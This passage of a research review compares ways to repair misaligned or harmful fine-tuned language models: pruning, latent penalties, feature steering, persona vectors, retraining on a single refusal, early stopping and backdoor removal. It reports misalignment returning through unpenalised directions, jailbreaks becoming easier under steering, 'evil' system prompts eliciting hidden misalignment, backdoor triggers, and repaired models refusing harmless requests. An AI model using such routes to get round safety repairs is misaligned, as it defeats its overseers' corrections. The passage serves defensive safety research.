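To test the effect of further training, Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to prune the weights behind harmful answers from three aligned models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned unpruned models on the same examples.

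When Orgad and colleagues read the answers, they found that the usual classifier often gave high scores to text that had only the form of a harmful answer. Those scores had suggested that much of the ability had returned. In one case, a pruned and retrained Llama model was asked to develop a tool for faking business reviews, and it named the tool and described it in a sentence. The classifier gave this answer 0.81 and gave the unpruned model's answer, which listed the tool's features in detail, 0.95. In another case, the pruned model condemned a genocide that the prompt had told it to praise, but received a higher harmfulness score than the unpruned model, which had complied.

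They therefore asked another model to rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. In these tests, the start of a compliant answer was also written for the model being tested. The median rating was 9 for all three unpruned models, while the pruned models received many more ratings between 1 and 4, so the recovery was partial.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts how the model produces harmful answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. The quick recovery fits this conclusion, since 30 examples can hardly teach a model chemistry or programming. The conclusion also means that pruning counts as suppression under the higher standard, which requires the ability itself to disappear.

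Pruning worked fairly well as a repair, since the pruned models were harder to make useful to an attacker than the aligned models they came from, at least with this much training. More training examples might remove this difference, and a model fine-tuned on harmful data before pruning might regain the harmful behaviour faster.

### Misalignment that returns with longer training

*BLOCK-EM*, the training-time method from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, shows how a model can get around a block on specific latents. They chose 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During fine-tuning they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and added a penalty to the loss. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

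max(0, value in the trained model − value in the original)²

If the original value is 1.0, a rise to 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.25 and a fall to 0.8 adds none. For latents that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead of rises. A factor λ weights the total penalty relative to the ordinary training loss.

After one pass through the bad financial advice, the penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Across six fields, a λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and increased incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. Unlike the models in Nadaf's experiment, these models still learned to give the bad advice in their own field almost as well as without the penalty. Penalising random latents did not reduce misalignment.

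With more training, misalignment returned, even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000 it reached about 32% after two passes through the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The latents might have changed their meaning during training. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- Layers after the penalised one might have learned to produce the misalignment by themselves. But it also returned when those layers were frozen.
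- Earlier layers might have found other directions that have the same effect. Most of the evidence points to this.

To test the last explanation, they replaced the activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for every token the model generated. Misalignment fell to zero and the answers stayed coherent, even though the fine-tuned layers above it were unchanged. The harmful signal must therefore have passed through layer 20 in a form that the penalty didn't cover. A new search at that layer found 20 latents that could still steer the model towards or away from misalignment. Penalising these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during longer training.

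Nadaf reports a similar failure from a 2025 study of persona vectors, where penalising one trait direction led the model to represent the trait along others. Nadaf's own projection kept working through a second pass, perhaps because it blocks a direction completely, while a penalty only discourages its use. The results might also differ because Nadaf's model never learned the bad advice. In *BLOCK-EM*, the model did learn it, so training could keep pushing the model towards other directions.

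### How much this matters for a finished model

Training-time results don't carry over directly to repair. Blocking Nadaf's subspace during training prevented all the misalignment, but projecting the subspace out afterwards removed only about a third. Once a model has learned a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on more than what the model needed to learn it.

Misalignment returned under *BLOCK-EM* because training kept rewarding the bad advice, so the model learned another way to produce it. This is less worrying for a finished model, whose weights can't adapt around a repair unless someone trains it further. The risk arises when a company fine-tunes the model again, as hosting companies routinely do. Several sets of latents can carry misalignment, so cutting one set would leave the others available to the next round of training.

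Neither training-time study measured that risk, because both kept the block in place during the second pass through the data. The missing experiment would be to repair a misaligned model, then fine-tune both the repaired model and the original model, from before the harmful fine-tuning, on the same bad advice with no protection. If both became misaligned after about the same number of examples, the repair would have removed what the harmful fine-tuning added. If the repaired model became misaligned much sooner, the repair would only have suppressed it.

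## Collateral damage, and the comparison with retraining and rollback

A repair can permanently remove harmful behaviour but damage the model in other ways. It may reduce general ability, such as factual knowledge or reasoning. It may undo the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach, as Antidote partly did with school mathematics. It may make the model refuse harmless requests, as Llama did with most questions about money after Orgad and colleagues pruned it. It may also weaken safety elsewhere, for instance by making jailbreaks easier.

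Losing a skill isn't always damage. Nadaf's projection stopped a model from learning to give reckless financial advice, a skill few users would want. But a customer who had paid to teach a model a programming language would consider losing that skill damage.

The table gives a suitable test for each kind of damage and an invented example of an answer that shows it.

| Damage | Suitable test | Example |
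|---|---|---|
| Lost general ability | Exam questions from many subjects | A fluent explanation that ends in the wrong answer |
| Lost fine-tuned skill | New examples of the user's task | A tidy database query that returns the wrong rows |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless prompts with alarming words | A polite refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program |
| Weakened safety elsewhere | Several sets of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | Clear instructions for committing fraud |

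### Why coherence and perplexity miss most of the damage

All four example answers would pass a coherence check, because a coherence score measures only whether an answer makes sense. A model can become wrong, unhelpful or unsafe and still score well.

Perplexity, another common check, measures how well a model predicts an existing text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

A repair can damage a model's recall of a fact while barely changing its perplexity. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 7.39. In a 500-token passage, one token states a fact, and a repair lowers the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.1, so the model now usually gets the fact wrong. The loss on that token rises by 2.2 nats, but the average rises by only 0.004, and perplexity goes from 7.39 to 7.42. Perplexity on ordinary text is also a poor measure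 of refusals, because the model never has to answer a request.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy in both models they tested, over thousands of answers to exam questions. Coherence therefore accounted for only about 9% of the variation in whether answers were correct. Very incoherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time. Answers with the top coherence score were right 70% to 90% of the time, so 10% to 30% of them were still wrong.

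### Accuracy lost to feature steering

The same experiment shows how far steering can reduce a model's abilities. Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny", finds sparse autoencoder latents that match it and changes their values. They applied it to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 14 descriptions and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For comparison, they asked the models to behave as described.

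| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 64.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Request in the prompt | 66.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B | None | 85.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Request in the prompt | 86.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 73.4 | 3.9 |

Steering changed the models' style more than the request did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The loss varied greatly between styles. In the 8B model, accuracy was 61% with steering towards concise answers and 25% with steering towards educational ones.

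Sprejer and colleagues measured the harm from steering in general by adding styles to healthy models, whereas a repair turns down a few latents in a damaged one. They also tested only one tool at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have done less harm. They counted an answer as wrong if it lacked a choice in the required format, so part of the accuracy loss may come from garbled text rather than lost knowledge. Still, Wang and colleagues used the same operation to repair GPT-4o and set no limit on lost accuracy.

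The collateral damage also depends on the model. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports that steering towards personas associated with good reasoning slightly improved three models on a harder version of MMLU, but cut the accuracy of a fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, from 53.0% to 38.5%.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept, including prompts, fine-tuning and many forms of steering. It combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and jailbreaks. Any form of steering that made the models express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects. The methods ranked differently on different measures, so a method that looks harmless on one test may do badly on another.

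Their results for difference of means, the usual way to find a misalignment direction, suggest that testing a repaired model only in English could miss about half the damage in other languages. In the 2B model, steering along such directions raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in four other languages. But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. This was again steering towards a concept, so the sizes may not carry over to ablation.

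### Directions that overlap with refusal

Removing one direction can also change how strongly a model refuses. Let d be the direction to remove, r the direction associated with refusal, and c the cosine similarity between them. Ablating d from an activation h changes the component along r by

−(h·d)c

If h·d is 2.6, the refusal component falls by 0.78 when c is 0.3 and rises by 0.78 when c is −0.3. An edit aimed at something else can therefore make a model easier to jailbreak or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

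In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness or self-awareness, then gave each model 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, such as forbidding the model to apologise, steering raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

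The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted most of this variation. For one jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest. The jailbreak worked more often when the vector pointed away from refusal and less often when it pointed towards it. The overlap also affected harmless prompts. The Qwen models refused far more of them when steered with a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which was aligned with refusal.

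To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before steering with it. This shrank the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap explains only part of the damage, even though it predicts it well. Refusal may occupy several directions, or later layers may restore the removed component, as can happen after other ablations.

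Overlap is a much poorer guide to side effects in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that similarity between directions explains at most 23% of how steering one behaviour affects another, across 67 behaviours in three open models. In some pairs, steering towards the first behaviour strengthened the second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Cosine similarity can't account for this difference because it has the same value whichever behaviour is steered.

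Neither study repaired a harmful model, but the formula still applies to a repair. Checking the cosine with the refusal direction takes almost no effort, though a jailbreak test is still needed even if the value is low.

### Persona vectors and safety

Persona vectors are directions for character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can subtract them from a finished model's activations or add them during fine-tuning and remove them afterwards. Adding them is meant to keep the model from learning the trait by supplying it from outside. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended this preventive use in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU.

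Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering also preserved safety in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught them to make things up, while adding the matching persona vector at increasing strengths. Across these strengths, each model's MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. But the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. The vector changed refusals far more than it changed fabrication, the trait it was meant to prevent, which still appeared in at least 70% of answers.

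The side effect was welcome in this case. Training on the made-up answers seems to have eroded the models' refusals, and the vector may have mainly counteracted that. But scores on two standard checks, MMLU and coherence, barely moved while safety changed by 39 to 85 points, so a drop in safety could also have gone unnoticed.

A single safety test can be misleading. When Tang and colleagues prevented sycophancy in the larger Qwen model, its HarmBench score did not change, a second benchmark showed slightly fewer harmful answers, and a third showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

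Subtracting the vectors from finished models is closer to a repair, but Tang and colleagues did this only to the original models, before any harmful fine-tuning. After the subtraction, each trait appeared in less than 6% of answers, and coherence usually stayed above 89%. The exception was in Llama, where subtracting the vector for making things up reduced coherence to 40% at the highest strength.

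*SteeringSafety* (2025) similarly reports that steering in general affects safety more than ability. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, but steering the refusal direction altered many other safety behaviours. Most of the methods tested were designed to remove refusals, so the results are weaker evidence about edits meant to make a model safer.

### Retraining on a small number of good examples

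Retraining is the main alternative to these repairs, and it can work with little data. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

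After retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another field mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour and leave more of the narrow fault in place. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps.

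Retraining on one example can be enough to restore lost refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained damaged models for ten passes on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines. They picked it from 256 candidates using an algorithm designed to find the example that best restores the original model's behaviour on harmful requests while preserving performance on the new task.

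After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 95.5% of harmful test requests. Retraining on a single exchange reduced this to zero. The rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with a useful task, retraining lowered performance on that task by at most a few tenths of a point. Retraining worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples.

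The safety example has to be general. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was still 16.4% when the example was a refusal to write malware and 15.2% when it was a refusal to give personal financial advice. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably reduced task performance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 components of each weight matrix's gradient accounted for 92% of its squared size, and the gradient from one general refusal largely overlapped with the average gradient from many. One example therefore moves the weights in much the same direction as a whole safety dataset. The overlap is more remarkable than the low number of components, because each token contributes one component to a matrix's gradient, so any short example will produce a gradient with few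 components.

The repaired models may refuse too much. Both answered fewer harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning, when Mistral answered 23.6% and Qwen 12.1%. The main comparisons include no harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same correction directly to the weights at different strengths. Above 1.2 times the normal strength, the model began to reject harmless requests and its task score dropped quickly.

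### Retraining, cutting and rollback on the same model

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method directly with Antidote and with DirectionAlign, which resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write SQL database queries and then applied each repair. The SQL score measures how closely the model's queries match the correct ones.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | SQL score | MMLU (%) | Extra GPU hours |
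|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 14.9 | 45.8 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 15.4 | 99.4 | 45.8 | – |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 44.1 | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1 | 96.8 | 44.9 | 1.33 |
| One safety example | 0.0 | 99.4 | 45.8 | 0.02 |

The first row is also what a full rollback would give. A rollback restores safety completely but loses almost everything the model learned about SQL. Antidote kept most of the SQL skill but removed less than a third of the harmful answers. Resetting selected weights did much better. Retraining on one example took about a minute and matched the rollback on safety and the fine-tuned model on SQL.

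The comparison covers only one model and a harmless dataset, and the winning method's developers ran it. They had less reason to tune Antidote, whose results depend heavily on the share of weights it deletes. However, the SLDR experiments had a similar result. Retraining two layers on 100 safe answers beat Antidote on both safety and accuracy. Both comparisons concern lost refusals, so they don't show how retraining compares with direction ablation or latent steering on emergent misalignment.

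### Stopping before the harm appears

Training for less time can sometimes avoid the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding skill by that checkpoint. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

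OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the experiment used a lower learning rate, 3% of the default, instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

Early stopping failed for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after 90% of the training progress. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after 39%. The advice is about harming people, so a model can hardly learn it without doing worse on questions about human safety.

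The method also requires saved checkpoints or the data for another run, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. "Not significantly more misaligned" is a lenient standard, because a small difference may go undetected.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tried to bring the misalignment back with system prompts, such as one telling the model to be evil. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this produced 45% misaligned answers in the early-stopped model, 36% in the model trained on secure code and 74% in the fully trained one. In Qwen3-235B, malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts produced 43% to 48% misaligned answers in the early-stopped model, 21% to 27% in the secure-code model and 52% to 53% in the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen.

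### When cutting could still be the better choice

Limited compute is a weak reason to prefer pruning or ablation to retraining. Direction ablation needs no gradients, so it can run on hardware with too little memory for training. But in the SQL comparison, retraining took half as long as Antidote, and finding latents requires a sparse autoencoder that may take far more compute to train than any of these repairs. Retraining can also need less data, because it can use one general refusal, which is easier to write than the hundreds of harmful answers that most pruning and ablation methods use to locate their target.

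Without an old checkpoint, a defender can't roll back the model or restore earlier weights, but can still retrain it. Zhang and colleagues used the original model to select their example, but the same exchange worked on several different models, so a defender could reuse it. Antidote doesn't need an old checkpoint either, but it performed worse in the direct comparison.

The case for pruning or ablation is stronger when someone needs to know what the repair changed. An engineer who turns down a latent for sarcastic advice can name it, read the texts that activate it and undo the repair, whereas retraining changes many unlabelled weights at once. This advantage applies mainly to latents, since an engineer can learn very little from a list of 50,000 pruned weights, and even a well-labelled latent can have side effects that its label doesn't suggest. The comparison with Antidote didn't test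 this advantage. A fair test would measure how often auditors correctly predict each repair's side effects.

The strongest argument for pruning or ablation is that retraining may only hide the harmful behavior. Some of the insecure coding survived retraining in the health-advice experiment, which supports this concern but doesn't show that pruning or ablation would have removed more. Wang and colleagues steered the misaligned models as well as retraining one, but they judged the steering by misalignment and incoherence. Schreiber and Goldstein object that without a measure of task performance, the steering results can't be compared directly with other remedies. To see which repair leaves less of the harmful behavior, researchers could retrain one copy of the insecure-code model and use pruning or ablation on another, then measure how much insecure code each writes and test both with the "evil"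 system prompt.

For backdoors, the available evidence favours retraining. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, then retrained them on the usual single refusal example, which did not contain the trigger. Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger fell from 92.7% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 92.7% to 10.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B. SafeSeek's pruning also disabled backdoors, but it required knowing the trigger.
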